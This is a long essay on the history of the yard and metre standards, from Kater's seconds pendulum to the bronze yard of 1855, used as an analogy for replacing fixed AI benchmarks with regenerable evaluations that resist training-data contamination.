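# Standards Defined by Procedure: The History of the Metre and the Replacement of Frozen AI Benchmarks

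## Standards kept as objects and standards kept as procedures

A standard of measurement is the reference that gives a unit its size. A carpenter's ruler is right because somebody checked it against a better ruler, which had been checked against a better one, and so on up to whatever people have agreed to call a metre. That standard can be an object, such as a metal bar in a vault, or a procedure, such as hanging a weight on a cord, adjusting the cord until each swing takes one second, and using the cord's length as the unit. In the nineteenth century, a pendulum procedure of this kind proved less reliable than metal bars, and bars remained the standard until 1960, when an international conference adopted a procedure based on the wavelength of light.

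People who test artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. Most AI tests are fixed lists of questions that every new model answers. These lists become less useful as their questions and answers enter models' training data, so many researchers want procedures that produce new questions for each test. The pendulum was also a procedure, and people chose an object over it. Whether the same will happen to procedures for writing questions depends on why the pendulum failed, and on whether they share its fault or are more like the standard based on light.

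### What a standard does

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. Its entry *5.1 measurement standard* describes a standard as the "realization of the definition of a given quantity", with a stated value and uncertainty, for use as a reference.

An artefact standard is a particular object, like the metre bar of 1889. A cook who always measures rice with the same old cup has an artefact standard too, and the recipe works only as long as the cup survives. A procedural standard is a set of steps, or a constant of nature, from which anyone with the right equipment can recreate the unit. For example, anyone can find zero on an unmarked Celsius thermometer by standing it in a bowl of crushed ice and water, waiting, and marking the level. A realisation is one particular carrying out of the procedure, such as one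 laboratory's bowl of ice. A realisation can be faulty even when the procedure is sound, as when salt in the ice makes the zero mark too low.

When a standard is an object, its definition and its realisation are the same thing, as NIST, the US national measurement institute, explains in its edition of the handbook of metric units. The bar cannot be the wrong length, because the metre is defined as the length of the bar. NIST grants that this is simple and clear, but warns that objects carry a risk of "loss, damage or change". When a standard is a procedure, laboratories can realise the unit independently, at any place and time, and can adopt better equipment without changing the definition. Replacing an artefact standard with a procedural one is called dematerialisation. The idea is as old as the metric system. According to NIST's *Historical notes on the development of the International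 System of Units*, a natural length such as that of a pendulum beating seconds already seemed the more desirable basis at the end of the eighteenth century, but practical considerations led to metal instead.

A procedure can still produce errors, and many of them come from how it is carried out. The official term closest to a procedural standard is "intrinsic standard", which is based on a reproducible property of a phenomenon or substance. According to JCGM's *5.10 intrinsic measurement standard*, part of the uncertainty comes from the value that experts have agreed on, and part from how a laboratory builds, runs and maintains its own version. The entry also mentions periodic verification and notes that such standards need care and are not immune to outside influences. According to NIST's history, when a definition names a particular physical state, no laboratory can, even in principle,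 realise the unit more accurately than it can produce that state.

### What "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls the pendulum less reliable than the bars could be criticizing any of three properties, and a standard can have one without the others.

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same people repeat a measurement with the same equipment. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* also requires the same procedure and place, and a short interval between measurements. Someone who steps on the bathroom scales twice in a minute and reads the same weight has checked repeatability. Reproducibility is agreement between results when the definition stays the same but the people, equipment or place change. Comparing the bathroom scales with those at the doctor's surgery checks reproducibility, and the two may differ by two kilograms even if each gives the same reading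 every time.

The remaining property is constancy of meaning over years or decades, which can be lost through drift, a slow change in what a standard represents. A cloth tape measure that stretches with use will give smaller readings for the same waist. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift* limits the term to changes in the instrument, as opposed to changes in the thing measured, but the two can be very hard to tell apart in practice. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder, with copies in many countries. When metrologists compared the original copies with it around 1990, they found a median difference of about 25 micrograms, or 25 parts in a billion, according to NIST. They could repeat the comparison and get the same answer, but the comparison alone could not show whether the copies or the cylinder had changed, because the cylinder weighed exactly one kilogram by definition.

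An object and a procedure tend to fail in different ways. Everyone who uses a standard bar must go back to that one bar, directly or through copies, so the concern is what happens to it over time. A well-chosen procedure should mean the same thing in a hundred years, but two laboratories may not carry it out the same way.

All three properties matter for AI tests. A model that picks its words partly at random may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next, which makes its results less repeatable. Two laboratories may fail to reproduce each other's scores because they phrase the instructions differently or mark the answers by different rules. A score of 80% in 2026 may not mean what it meant in 2021, even if the test is unchanged.

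### Frozen benchmarks and regenerable evaluations

A frozen benchmark is an AI test whose items (its individual questions or tasks) are fixed and reused for every model. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes the usual practice as releasing a dataset once and reusing it indefinitely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of tests for harmful or unsafe behaviour, found that 186 of the benchmarks it covered, or 89%, use fixed data.

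A regenerable evaluation is an AI test defined by a procedure that produces new items each time somebody runs it. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) sorts the ways of getting new items into two families. The first collects material more recent than the model. LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and ForecastBench do this by drawing on new web data at regular intervals. The second rebuilds an existing benchmark, whether by rule (the same arithmetic problem with different numbers) or by having a language model or people rewrite the items. Some of these methods are easier to repeat than others. Anyone can rerun a published program that fills numbers into a template, next year or in another country. But a collection of problems that appeared online in March depends on what people posted that month, so a second team that follows the same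 steps in June will get different problems.

The main reason for abandoning frozen test items is contamination, the presence of those items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of web text, which can include published benchmarks. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that contamination ranges from exact copies to passages that only overlap in meaning, so a search for matching strings will miss some of it. According to *M-GATE* (2026), testers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, and the risk grows as a benchmark ages. The effect can be large enough to see directly. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly filled in missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, 57% of the time, which *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites as a sign of memorisation.

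This is an unusual kind of drift. The wording of the question stays the same, but a correct answer that once showed skill may later show only memorization. Under JCGM's strict definition, the instrument has not drifted, because the change is in the model, but the effect for anyone reading the scores is the same as if it had. Metal bars did not have this problem, because the objects measured against them could not learn the standard.

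The other reason is that scores get close to the maximum. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which GPT-4 had already come close to full marks with suitable prompting. Once several models score that high, the test can no longer rank them. A procedure that generates new questions of the same difficulty solves the problem of leaked answers, but scores will stay near the maximum unless its users can also make the questions harder.

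Evaluators fear losing the ability to compare models across time and between laboratories. If one model answers January's questions and another answers June's, the second may score higher because June's were easier. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair software, describes this trade-off in its own field. Fixed tests allow controlled, reproducible comparison but leak over time. Freshly collected tests leak less but are hard to maintain, because checking new tasks by hand costs too much and the quality of automatically built ones is hard to guarantee. The survey recommends fixed tests for comparing methods under a stable protocol and fresh ones for judging what the latest models can do.

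That advice is sensible for someone with one question at a time, but it leaves a field with two sets of results that may not agree. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found rank correlations of only about 0.65 to 0.72 between its own refreshed test and two fixed ones, where 1 would mean the same order of models. It attributed the disagreement to contamination, though tests with different content would disagree somewhat even without it.

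Some testers keep a fixed set of items but hide it. *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation, has a private test set and a public leaderboard, but its results are harder to reproduce because outsiders cannot run the items themselves. Saxon and colleagues cite evidence that developers' models come to fit even a hidden test if it never changes. New questions may also closely resemble old ones, and *Uncheatable Eval* concludes that recency alone does not show that a test set is clean.

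### Proposals to borrow from measurement science

Three Google researchers, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, made the earliest of the detailed proposals in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They complained that their colleagues compared systems on a benchmark without asking whether it could detect the small differences between them. They wanted every benchmark to come with the specifications of a scientific instrument, including its precision (how much repeated measurements scatter) and its resolution (the smallest difference it can detect).

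Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, a list of 353 pairs of words. Between 13 and 16 people had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and an AI system did well if it ranked the pairs in the same order as the average human rating. Welty and colleagues compared these ratings to "the original meter rod". They then repeated the procedure, which nobody can do with a rod, by giving the same pairs and the original guidelines to 50 new raters. The new averages put the pairs in much the same order as the old ones (a rank correlation of 0.87), but some pairs' scores changed much more than others. "Situation" and "conclusion" went from 4.81 to 4.80, while "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the pairs that changed most contained proper names, including some of people who had become more or less famous since the first ratings.

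Four AI systems ranked in the same order on the original ratings and on two re-runs, but their scores dropped so far that the worst system on the original ratings scored higher than the best one on the second re-run. The stable order is only weak evidence that repeating a procedure preserves rankings, because a separate analysis in the same paper found no statistically significant difference between any two of the four systems. The re-runs also replaced only the answer key and kept the same word pairs as test items.

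Saxon and colleagues proposed a separate profession of "model metrology". Their precedent is the microscope, which scientists first built for themselves and later bought from specialists. They argue that a good test should cover a concrete task whose limits an expert can state, generate fresh examples, and be easy for others to run with their own models and rules. Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. A Canadian court held the airline liable. To catch such failures in advance, a language model could play a long series of difficult customers, such as a child pulling pranks or a panicked traveller, while fixed rules determine whether the chatbot has broken company policy.

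They concede that "even dynamic benchmarks will go stale", because models can learn to exploit the quirks of whatever generates or supervises the test, and they expect practitioners to keep renewing the generators. They aim to predict how a system will perform in a particular job. A test that an airline builds around its own policies may do this very well but still give a bank nothing to compare its own chatbot with, so the proposal addresses the problem of leaked test items better than the lack of a common scale.

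*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) is more concerned with a common scale. It sketches a research programme and reports no experiments. Perrier wants results that researchers can compare across models, tasks and research groups, and asks them to state what kind of scale they are using. A leaderboard ranks models without measuring how far apart they are. Saying that one year's progress was twice another's requires a scale with equal intervals, and Perrier suggests looking for one in psychometrics, which infers abilities from answers to test items. The programme would also take calibration and traceability (an unbroken chain of comparisons back to an agreed reference) from metrology. These apply most readily to physical quantities such as a computer's energy use. Perrier also raises a difficulty that the keepers of metal bars seldom had to consider. The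 classical notion of reliability assumes that the thing being measured stays the same between measurements, but developers retrain and adjust AI systems. When a score changes, a tester may not know whether the test or the model has changed.

Similar requests have since appeared in the AI safety literature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists metrology among its priorities and finds that current risk assessment methods generally need more standardisation, repeatability and precision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration. It names MEDFAIR as an exception because it ties fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance.

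Welty and colleagues come closest to the history of the metre, but they use the rod to explain what a reference is and do not examine what happened when people tried to replace it with a procedure. No published work seems to compare regenerable AI tests with the pendulum standard, which was rejected in favour of bars. The comparison is therefore new analysis that critics have not yet examined.

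## The pendulum that was meant to restore the yard, 1790 to 1841

A pendulum ties a length to a time. For a small weight on a light cord, Lenzen and Multhauf (1966), in *Development of Gravity Pendulums in the 19th Century*, give the time of one swing from side to side as T = π√(l/g), where l is the length of the cord and g is the acceleration of a falling body. The formula holds for small swings, and the heaviness of the weight makes no difference. If each swing takes exactly one second, then

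length = g/π²

In much of Europe, g is about 9.81 metres per second squared, so a pendulum that takes one second to swing each way is about 0.994 metres long. Anyone who could check a clock against the stars could therefore, in principle, recover the same length without copying a metal bar. The Royal Society in London proposed this "seconds pendulum" as a unit of length in 1660, and others repeated the idea for more than a century.

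However, g changes from place to place, so the procedure yields a single length only once people have agreed where to carry it out. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a clock that kept good time in Paris to Cayenne, near the equator in South America, where it lost 2 minutes and 28 seconds a day. Richer also set up a simple pendulum and measured it several times a week for ten months. It had to be about 2.8 mm shorter than in Paris to beat seconds. Christiaan Huygens explained this by the earth's rotation, which offsets a little of gravity near the equator, and Isaac Newton added that a rotating earth must bulge there. Modern values of g give a seconds pendulum of about 991 mm at the equator and 996 mm at the poles.

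In 1790 an agreement looked possible. Agnoli and D'Agostini's *Why does the meter beat the second?* describes three plans from that period. In April the French politician Talleyrand proposed the seconds pendulum at 45° latitude. A few months later Thomas Jefferson, then US Secretary of State, proposed a swinging rod, and moved his reference latitude from 38° to 45° to match the French. A uniform rod swung from one end keeps time with a simple pendulum two-thirds as long, so Jefferson's would have been about a metre and a half. In Britain, Sir John Riggs Miller wanted to use the latitude of London.

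### The French choose the meridian and keep the pendulum in reserve

A year later, the French decided against the pendulum. On 19 March 1791 five members of the Académie des sciences, among them Borda, Laplace and Condorcet, presented a report that compared it with a quarter of the equator and a quarter of the meridian, the circle that runs through both poles. They granted that most people preferred the pendulum. It was easier to measure and check, and a country that adopted it later would not have to send observers to the site of the original measurement.

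The commissioners rejected the seconds pendulum on principle, because a second is an arbitrary fraction of a day and any pendulum brings time and gravity into the definition of a length. To avoid the arbitrary second, they considered a pendulum so long that a single swing would take a whole day, and worked out that one ten-billionth of its length would make a practical unit of about 27 French inches. But that definition would still depend on time, and they thought it more natural to base a unit of length on another length. The equator itself was too far away to measure, so they chose one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator.

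The commissioners did not claim that the pendulum was less accurate. They admitted that a critic might call the law for the length of a degree of meridian less certain than the law for pendulums. Agnoli and D'Agostini suspect that the commission still picked this fraction of the meridian because it was close to the length of the seconds pendulum. According to the commission's report, the two lengths differed by about one part in 145.

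Nobody could survey a meridian again each time a metal bar needed checking, so the commission also planned a fallback. Observers at 45° latitude would count the swings that a pendulum exactly one metre long made in a day, corrected to a vacuum, sea level and the temperature of melting ice. If the bars were lost, anyone could adjust a pendulum until it made that number of swings, and its length would be a metre.

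The commission gave no number, but it is easy to work out. Agnoli and D'Agostini quote an early estimate of 993.53 mm for the seconds pendulum at 45°. A pendulum's rate varies with the inverse square root of its length, so a one-metre pendulum makes

86,400 × √(993.53/1000) ≈ 86,120 swings a day.

Miscounting the daily total of 86,120 swings by one would make the metre wrong by about 0.023 mm, roughly a third of the thickness of a human hair. The proportional error in the length is twice the proportional error in the count.

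The French never had to rebuild the metre in this way. Britain lost its standard and had a law requiring that a pendulum be used to restore it, so the history of the yard is the better test of the French idea.

### Kater's reversible pendulum

The British law rested on the work of Captain Henry Kater, a member of a Royal Society committee on the problem. The formula for a simple pendulum assumes that all the weight sits at one point. In a real pendulum the weight is spread out, and its effective length is the distance from the pivot to a point called the "centre of oscillation". Calculating the position of that point requires a body of known shape and perfectly even density. Kater reports in *An Account of Experiments for Determining the Length of the Pendulum* (1818) that he first tried to obtain a sufficiently uniform rod, and after many failures concluded that nobody could make one.

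Huygens had proved that a pendulum hung from its centre of oscillation swings in the same time as it does from its original pivot. Kater used this result to build a brass bar with two steel knife edges, about 39.4 inches apart and facing each other, so that the bar could hang from either one. He slid small weights along the bar until it swung in the same time from either edge. The distance between the edges, which he could measure with microscopes, was then the length of the equivalent simple pendulum, whatever irregularities the brass contained.

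To count the swings, Kater hung the brass pendulum in front of a good clock in a friend's house in Portland Place, London. It swung slightly slower than the clock's pendulum, so the two drifted out of step and came back together every eight or nine minutes. Kater watched through a telescope and noted the second at which a white disc on the clock's pendulum vanished behind the brass one. If 504 seconds passed between two such moments, the brass pendulum had made 502 swings, or about 86,057 in a day. A mistake of a full second in one interval changed the daily count by only 0.63 of a swing.

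The apparatus caused more trouble than the counting. Kater had to discard his first series because the knife edges had dug into the steel plates that supported them, and he replaced the plates with agate ones. Partway through the next series the rate suddenly changed. He eventually traced the change to dry weather, which had made the small wooden pointers at the ends of the bar lighter.

Twelve sets of swings gave a length of about 39.133 inches for a seconds pendulum in air. Kater added 0.0054 inch to correct for the air and 0.0003 inch for the room's height of 83 feet above the sea, and arrived at 39.1386 inches. No set differed from the mean by more than 0.0003 inch, so he inferred that the result "cannot be very distant from the truth".

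That agreement was evidence only of repeatability, since an error common to all twelve sets would not have made them disagree. Kater discussed four possible sources of error: the distance between the knife edges, the number of swings, the temperature, and the shape of the edges. He did not include his correction for the air, which turned out to be the largest known error.

### The Act of 1824 and the fire of 1834

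Parliament passed its law on weights and measures in June 1824. Airy reproduces the clauses on length in *Account of the Construction of the New National Standard of Length* (1857). The law defined the yard by an artefact, as the distance at 62° Fahrenheit between two points on gold studs in a brass rod made in 1760 and kept by the Clerk of the House of Commons. The pendulum was only for replacing the rod if it was lost or damaged. The new yard then had to be in the proportion of 36 to 39.1393 to the length of a pendulum beating seconds in a vacuum at sea level in the latitude of London.

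The last figure differs from the one Kater published in 1818. Lenzen and Multhauf give his final value as 39.13929 inches, which rounds to the number in the Act. The revision of 0.0007 inch is more than twice the largest deviation among his twelve sets.

Kater had swung a pendulum in ordinary air, 83 feet above sea level, and calculated the corrections for a vacuum at sea level. The Act therefore described an ideal pendulum and gave it a number from one realisation.

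On 16 October 1834 the Houses of Parliament burned down. Searchers recovered the rod, but one of its gold studs had melted out, so one of the two points that defined the yard was lost.

Airy's account records no attempt to rebuild the yard with a pendulum. The usual summary, that the method "proved unreliable" (Crease, 2009, *Charles Sanders Peirce and the first absolute measurement standard*), gives the impression that somebody tried and failed. In 1838 the government asked a commission of scientists, headed by Airy as Astronomer Royal, what to do. The commissioners reported in December 1841 that the method in the Act "would not necessarily reproduce the length of the original yard". They based this on published criticisms of Kater's experiment, most of which had appeared before the fire. Airy recalls that opinion was already moving towards copies of the bar by then.

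### The faults the commission listed

The commissioners named five faults without comparing their importance. Kater's paper and later experiments make it possible to estimate how much most of them mattered.

The reduction to sea level was doubtful. Gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the earth, so Kater calculated how much stronger it would be 83 feet lower down. He ignored the pull of the ground beneath the house, which offsets some of the loss of gravity with height. The French scientist Pierre Bouguer had allowed for this on high ground in Peru in the 1730s, but the right allowance depends on the density of the local rock. The commissioners credited the doubt to an 1819 paper by Thomas Young. The objection was fair, but Kater's entire correction was only 0.0003 inch.

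The correction for air was wrong by much more. Air holds a pendulum up slightly, which offsets part of gravity's pull and slows the swing. Kater allowed for this buoyancy. His brass pendulum was roughly 7,200 times heavier than the air it displaced, so he lengthened his result by one part in 7,200, the 0.0054 inch mentioned above. But a moving pendulum also drags some air along. That air adds to the mass that gravity has to move without adding to the pull, so the pendulum swings more slowly still. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel discovered this in the 1820s, unaware that a Frenchman, Du Buat, had found it in 1786. Edward Sabine, an artillery officer, and Francis Baily, an astronomer, then tested the pendulums in use in Britain. According to Airy, their work showed that Kater's correction should have been about 1.655 times as large.

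The effect on a rebuilt yard follows directly. Kater had added 0.00544 inch and should have added another 0.655 of that amount, or 0.0036 inch. A yard is 36/39.1393 of the pendulum, so the error in the yard is

0.0036 × 36/39.1393 ≈ 0.0033 inch.

Anyone who followed the Act and applied the proper correction would have found a longer pendulum than Kater's and made the new yard about 0.003 inch too long. Airy called this error "very conspicuous to the naked eye". The corresponding error in the pendulum's length was about twelve times the largest deviation among Kater's sets.

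The factor of 1.655 was not final, because the amount of air that a pendulum drags depends on its shape. Baily tested 41 pendulums. Sabine put Kater's bar, slightly altered, inside a vessel from which he could pump the air, as Sabine and Taylor describe in *Experiments on the Length of the Seconds Pendulum at the Royal Observatory* (1831). With the heavy weight at the bottom, a full atmosphere slowed the bar by about 12 swings a day, but Kater's correction allowed for only 6. For this pendulum, the true correction may have been nearer double Kater's, and the error in the yard nearer 0.005 inch.

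Baily also found that Kater had misjudged the pendulum's specific gravity, its density compared with water. This affects only the buoyancy correction, which is larger for a less dense pendulum. A one per cent error in the density would have changed the result by just 0.00005 inch.

The agate supports left some further doubt. If the plates are uneven, or give way a little under the knife edge, the pendulum does not turn about a fixed line. Sabine found that wide swings slowed the pendulum more than the standard formula predicted. He suspected that the knife edges were gliding on the agate, since Bessel had seen such movements with every kind of support he tried. In the position Sabine used for his final result, the extra correction was about a tenth of a swing a day, or 0.0001 inch in the length of the seconds pendulum.

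The last fault was in the brass scale against which Kater had measured the gap between his knife edges. The scale had once belonged to Sir George Shuckburgh and stood in for the legal yard. Its marks were on its upper surface, which stretches or shrinks a little when the bar bends, moving the marks with it. In 1826 Kater reported that unevenness in a table, almost too slight to detect, could cause discrepancies of 1/600 inch (0.0017 inch). On new bars he cured this by cutting away the metal at the ends and placing the marks at half the bar's depth, where bending hardly affects them, but he could not do this to Shuckburgh's scale.

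Metal scales also differed from each other. Kater gave the length of his pendulum as 39.1386 inches by Shuckburgh's scale and 39.1372 by one that had belonged to General Roy, the surveyor. His comparison of the two scales did not match Shuckburgh's, and he guessed that Shuckburgh had compared them before they reached the same temperature. Errors like these would affect a bar copied from another bar as much as a pendulum measured against a bar.

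### An error that repetition would have hidden

Kater's mistake about the air would have been harmless if everyone had repeated it. If a restorer in 1835 had built a pendulum like the original, swung it in similar air, and applied Kater's buoyancy correction, the resulting length would have been too short by the same 0.0036 inch as in 1818. Dividing that length into 39.1393 parts and taking 36 of them would have recovered the old yard. A restorer who corrected accurately for the air would have found a greater length, and the same division would have produced a yard that was too long.

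The procedure failed because the physics had improved. The Act specified a pendulum in a vacuum, and by 1835 the experts knew how to calculate or produce one more accurately than Kater had. The more closely they followed the Act's wording, the further their result would have been from the yard that Parliament wanted to restore. A law that told restorers to repeat Kater's steps, including his faulty correction for the air, might well have worked better.

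However, it would have worked only for errors that were the same each time. An uneven table or a dry week in July affects one measurement and not the next. The restorer would also have needed a pendulum of nearly the same shape as the original, since one of a different shape would drag a different amount of air.

Parliament could instead have kept the pendulum and corrected its stated length, but the correct length was uncertain. After his experiments in a near-vacuum at Greenwich, Sabine calculated that a seconds pendulum was 39.13734 inches long. He had not adjusted this for height above the sea, which would have added only a few ten-thousandths of an inch. If the air had been Kater's only error, Sabine should have found a length of about 39.143 inches, longer than the one in the Act, but his was shorter. A yard built from Sabine's length would have been nearly 0.002 inch too short, and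 one built by correcting Kater's method for the air would have been 0.003 inch too long.

So Kater's work, Sabine's, or both contained at least one other error, larger than the one in the air correction and in the opposite direction. One possible source is the distance between the knife edges, for which Sabine used Kater's 1817 measurement. Any wear or movement since then would have affected Sabine's result. The disagreement between the two results is stronger evidence against the pendulum than the air error alone, because it shows that the procedure was not reproducible. Experts could correct a known error, but they had no agreed explanation for why two skilled observers got different results with largely the same instrument in the same city.

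### A verdict on pendulums or on nature?

The commissioners recommended that Parliament repeal the pendulum clause and define the yard by a piece of metal alone. To restore the lost length, they turned to bars and scales already compared with the old yard. These included a tubular scale belonging to the Royal Astronomical Society and two iron bars made for the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency. They also wanted four sets of official copies of the new standards, one of them sealed inside the wall of a public building.

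For the yard, this was good advice. The iron bars had been compared directly with the original in 1834, the year of the fire, so a restorer needed only to use that comparison. The pendulum had been compared with the legal yard only through Shuckburgh's scale, and recovering the yard from it required a theory of moving air, an estimate of the ground's gravitational pull, and a sound pair of agate plates. The lost yard was also poorly suited to such a delicate method because its points were large and distorted, and Baily had noticed that observers disagreed about where their centres were.

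The commissioners were persuaded that people could always restore a standard from compared copies "more securely than by reference to any experiments referring to natural constants". They said the new yard should be "in no way defined by reference to any natural basis", and they ruled out both the pendulum and a degree of the meridian.

Their list of faults does not support so broad a claim. The sea-level, air and density corrections arise because a pendulum measures gravity, which is a poor candidate for a natural constant because it varies with latitude, height and the underlying rock. Even "the latitude of London" does not fully specify it. A natural standard that did not depend on gravity would avoid these problems. The fault in the agate plates was one of workmanship. The fault in Shuckburgh's scale was a defect of metal standards, and the commissioners trusted instrument makers to overcome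 it in the next set of bars. They could have expected similar improvements to the pendulum, since Sabine had already removed most of the air.

Airy gives the reason for the wider verdict. The pendulum had proved wrong in one respect and doubtful in another, and it seemed likely that any other physical reference would have similar undiscovered faults. This caution was sensible in 1841, when no better natural standard was ready for use, but it rested on a single case. The commissioners also had no comparable test of the alternative, because the copies they relied on were at most about ten years old, too new to show whether they would keep their length for a century. By the 1870s the American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce wrote, in a manuscript that Crease quotes, that metal standards had "more than once been found to have changed their lengths", and he proposed checking them against the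 wavelength of light.

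## The metal bars that were trusted instead, 1843 to 1936

The commissioners of 1841 believed that anyone could restore the yard "without sensible error" from bars already compared with it. Francis Baily, the astronomer who had tested many pendulums, began the work in 1843 with four such bars: the Royal Astronomical Society's scale, which was a brass tube five feet long, a brass scale that Kater had made for the Royal Society in 1831, and the Ordnance Survey's two iron bars. The private owner of a fifth bar refused to lend it.

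Baily compared them in pairs at his house in the first half of 1844, and Airy records repeated difficulties. In January, one of the iron bars measured 0.0013 to 0.0021 inch longer than the middle yard of the brass tube. In May, it measured 0.0012 inch shorter. Warmer weather caused most of this reversal. A yard of brass expands by about 0.00012 inch more than a yard of iron for each degree Fahrenheit, and the room had warmed by some 22 degrees, which accounts for 0.0028 inch of the 0.0030 inch change. But nobody could correct for temperature with confidence, because two thermometers from the same box, meant for the two iron bars, differed by a degree.

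Other discrepancies had no such explanation. The second iron bar measured slightly longer than the first, but it measured shorter after Baily levelled the first by slipping card under its supports. When he repeated this arrangement a few days later, the second bar was longer again. The brass tube, which Baily had compared with the old yard more carefully than anyone had compared the others, seemed to have shrunk. In 1835 it had been a little longer than two other tubes of the same design, and now it was shorter than both, a change of 0.0002 to 0.0003 inch. The committee stopped relying on it. Part of the case against the tube was based on a clerical error. Baily had also compared marks on its different sides and recorded the differences with the wrong signs. Airy reported this in 1858, three years after the new yard became law, and conceded that the tube had deserved more credit.

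Baily died in August 1844. Airy judged that the restoration of the yard was by then "indeterminate" and that any new standard would have to be a fresh start within the limits the old evidence allowed.

### How closely the old scales agreed

Richard Sheepshanks, a clergyman and astronomer, took over without pay. By 1848 he had measured a new brass bar against the old scales he still trusted and Shuckburgh's scale, which he trusted less. Each old scale had a recorded comparison with the lost yard, so each gave a separate value for the new bar.

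| Old scale used | Length of the new bar, in inches of the lost yard |
|---|---|
| Shuckburgh's scale, from 10 to 46 inches | 36.000280 |
| Shuckburgh's scale, from 0 to 36 inches | 36.000084 |
| Kater's scale for the Royal Society | 36.000229 |
| First Ordnance Survey bar | 36.000303 |
| Second Ordnance Survey bar | 36.000275 |

The highest and lowest values are 0.00022 inch apart, about a twelfth of the thickness of a human hair. Yards built from Sabine's pendulum length and from Kater's corrected one would have differed by more than twenty times as much. This is good evidence that the commissioners were right to prefer bars for this job. The evidence is stronger because Sheepshanks picked his scales for their history, before he knew whether they would agree. However, the five values are not fully independent, because those of both iron bars came from comparisons made in 1834. Sheepshanks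 found these comparisons "singularly discordant" and was "not a little mortified" that the evidence was so thin.

He soon gave up the brass bar because its engraved lines seemed to move as the light changed. After two more failed attempts, he settled on a bar called Bronze 28, which measured 35.999992 inches of the old yard. The last few digits mean very little because, according to Airy, the old yard's ragged dots left its own length uncertain by far more. The committee treated Bronze 28 and a nearly identical bar, Bronze 19, as exact copies, and in July 1855 Parliament made Bronze 19 the legal yard.

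### Temperature, supports and eyesight

A yard of bronze grows by 0.00034 inch when it warms by one degree Fahrenheit. That is more than the whole disagreement between the old scales, so Sheepshanks wanted to know the temperature to within one or two hundredths of a degree. No thermometer in England was accurate enough, so he made his own. He slid a thread of mercury along each glass tube to check that equal divisions held equal volumes, then fixed the scale with melting ice and steam. He also had to allow for the fact that boiling a thermometer lowered its freezing mark by a quarter to a third of a degree.

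The person looking through the microscope also gave off heat, so Kater had seldom made more than three comparisons in a morning, as he explained in *An Account of the Construction and Verification of a Copy* (1831). Sheepshanks worked in a cellar at Somerset House, with his microscopes fixed to stone piers. For most of the work, the two bars floated in mercury in a box surrounded by a trough of water, and he generally left them for at least eighteen hours before taking a reading.

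Bending was easier to cure. When Baily put thin wires under the ends of a bar, the marks on its upper surface moved closer together by about 0.0007 inch, while marks at half its depth moved by only about 0.0001. Airy worked out where to place the supports so that the bar's own weight would not alter the distance between marks even on the surface. For *n* supports that all push up equally, the gap between neighbouring supports should be

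length of bar / √(n² − 1)

A 38-inch bar needs its supports 22 inches apart if there are two, and 4.8 inches apart if there are eight. The new bars also had Kater's half-depth marks, set at the bottom of small wells, as a second protection against the effects of bending. Sheepshanks measured one bar on the recommended supports, then balanced on its middle, then held up by its ends. The measured length changed by less than 0.000002 inch.

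Sheepshanks never eliminated the differences between observers. Two people looking at the same engraved line through the same microscope may consistently set the crosshair in slightly different places. Astronomers already called this the "personal equation". In 1852 Sheepshanks brought in five other experienced observers. He himself found a bar called Bronze 7 to be 0.00004 inch longer than Bronze 28, while William Simms junior, whom he considered exceptionally accurate, found it 0.00003 inch shorter. Each man's own readings agreed far more closely than the two men's results did. As with Kater's pendulum, repeatability was good but reproducibility was poor, though the error here was some fifty times smaller. The committee could think of nothing better than to average the observers' results with equal weight.

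Airy estimated that the whole project took nearly 200,000 microscope readings. Sheepshanks had a fatal stroke on 29 July 1855, the day before the new yard became law.

### A bar and its instructions

Nobody could work out the length of a yard from the standard bar of 1855 alone. The bar is 38 inches long and has a gold plug near each end. Each plug has three fine lines across it, so several distances could be the yard. The legal description, which survives in the British schedule *Existing United Kingdom Primary Standards and Authorised Copies*, specifies the metal, the markings and the temperature of 62° Fahrenheit. The Act of 1855 defined the yard as the distance between the middle lines, measured from the point on each that is halfway between two further lines crossing it.

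None of the official copies was exactly the same length as the legal yard at 62°, so the committee calculated the temperature at which each had to be used to match it. The copy at the Royal Mint was a yard long at 61.94° and the one at Greenwich at 62.16°.

Those figures depend on what a degree is. The committee had no official thermometer, so it defined its degrees by the freezing point of water and the temperature of steam at a stated air pressure. It adjusted that pressure for latitude and height above the sea, because the weight of the mercury in a barometer varies with gravity. Airy wrote that any competent workman could make a thermometer from nature, but that only people with access to the national yard could copy it. The artefact standard for length therefore relied on a procedural standard for temperature. This made the yard depend very slightly on gravity, which the commissioners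 had tried to avoid.

### The platinum metre and its successor

The French had also ended up with a bar. The astronomers Delambre and Méchain surveyed the meridian between Dunkirk and Barcelona, and in 1799 a platinum bar based on their result became the legal metre and went into the national archives. The bar was about 0.2 mm shorter than the meridian definition required, mainly because the plumb line at the southern end of the survey hung at a slightly different angle than the calculation assumed.

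In proportion, that is about twice the error that Kater's air correction would have caused in the yard. Yet it did little harm, because the French were creating a new length, not recovering an existing one as the British needed to. Once everyone had copied the platinum bar, it no longer mattered much whether the bar matched the Earth.

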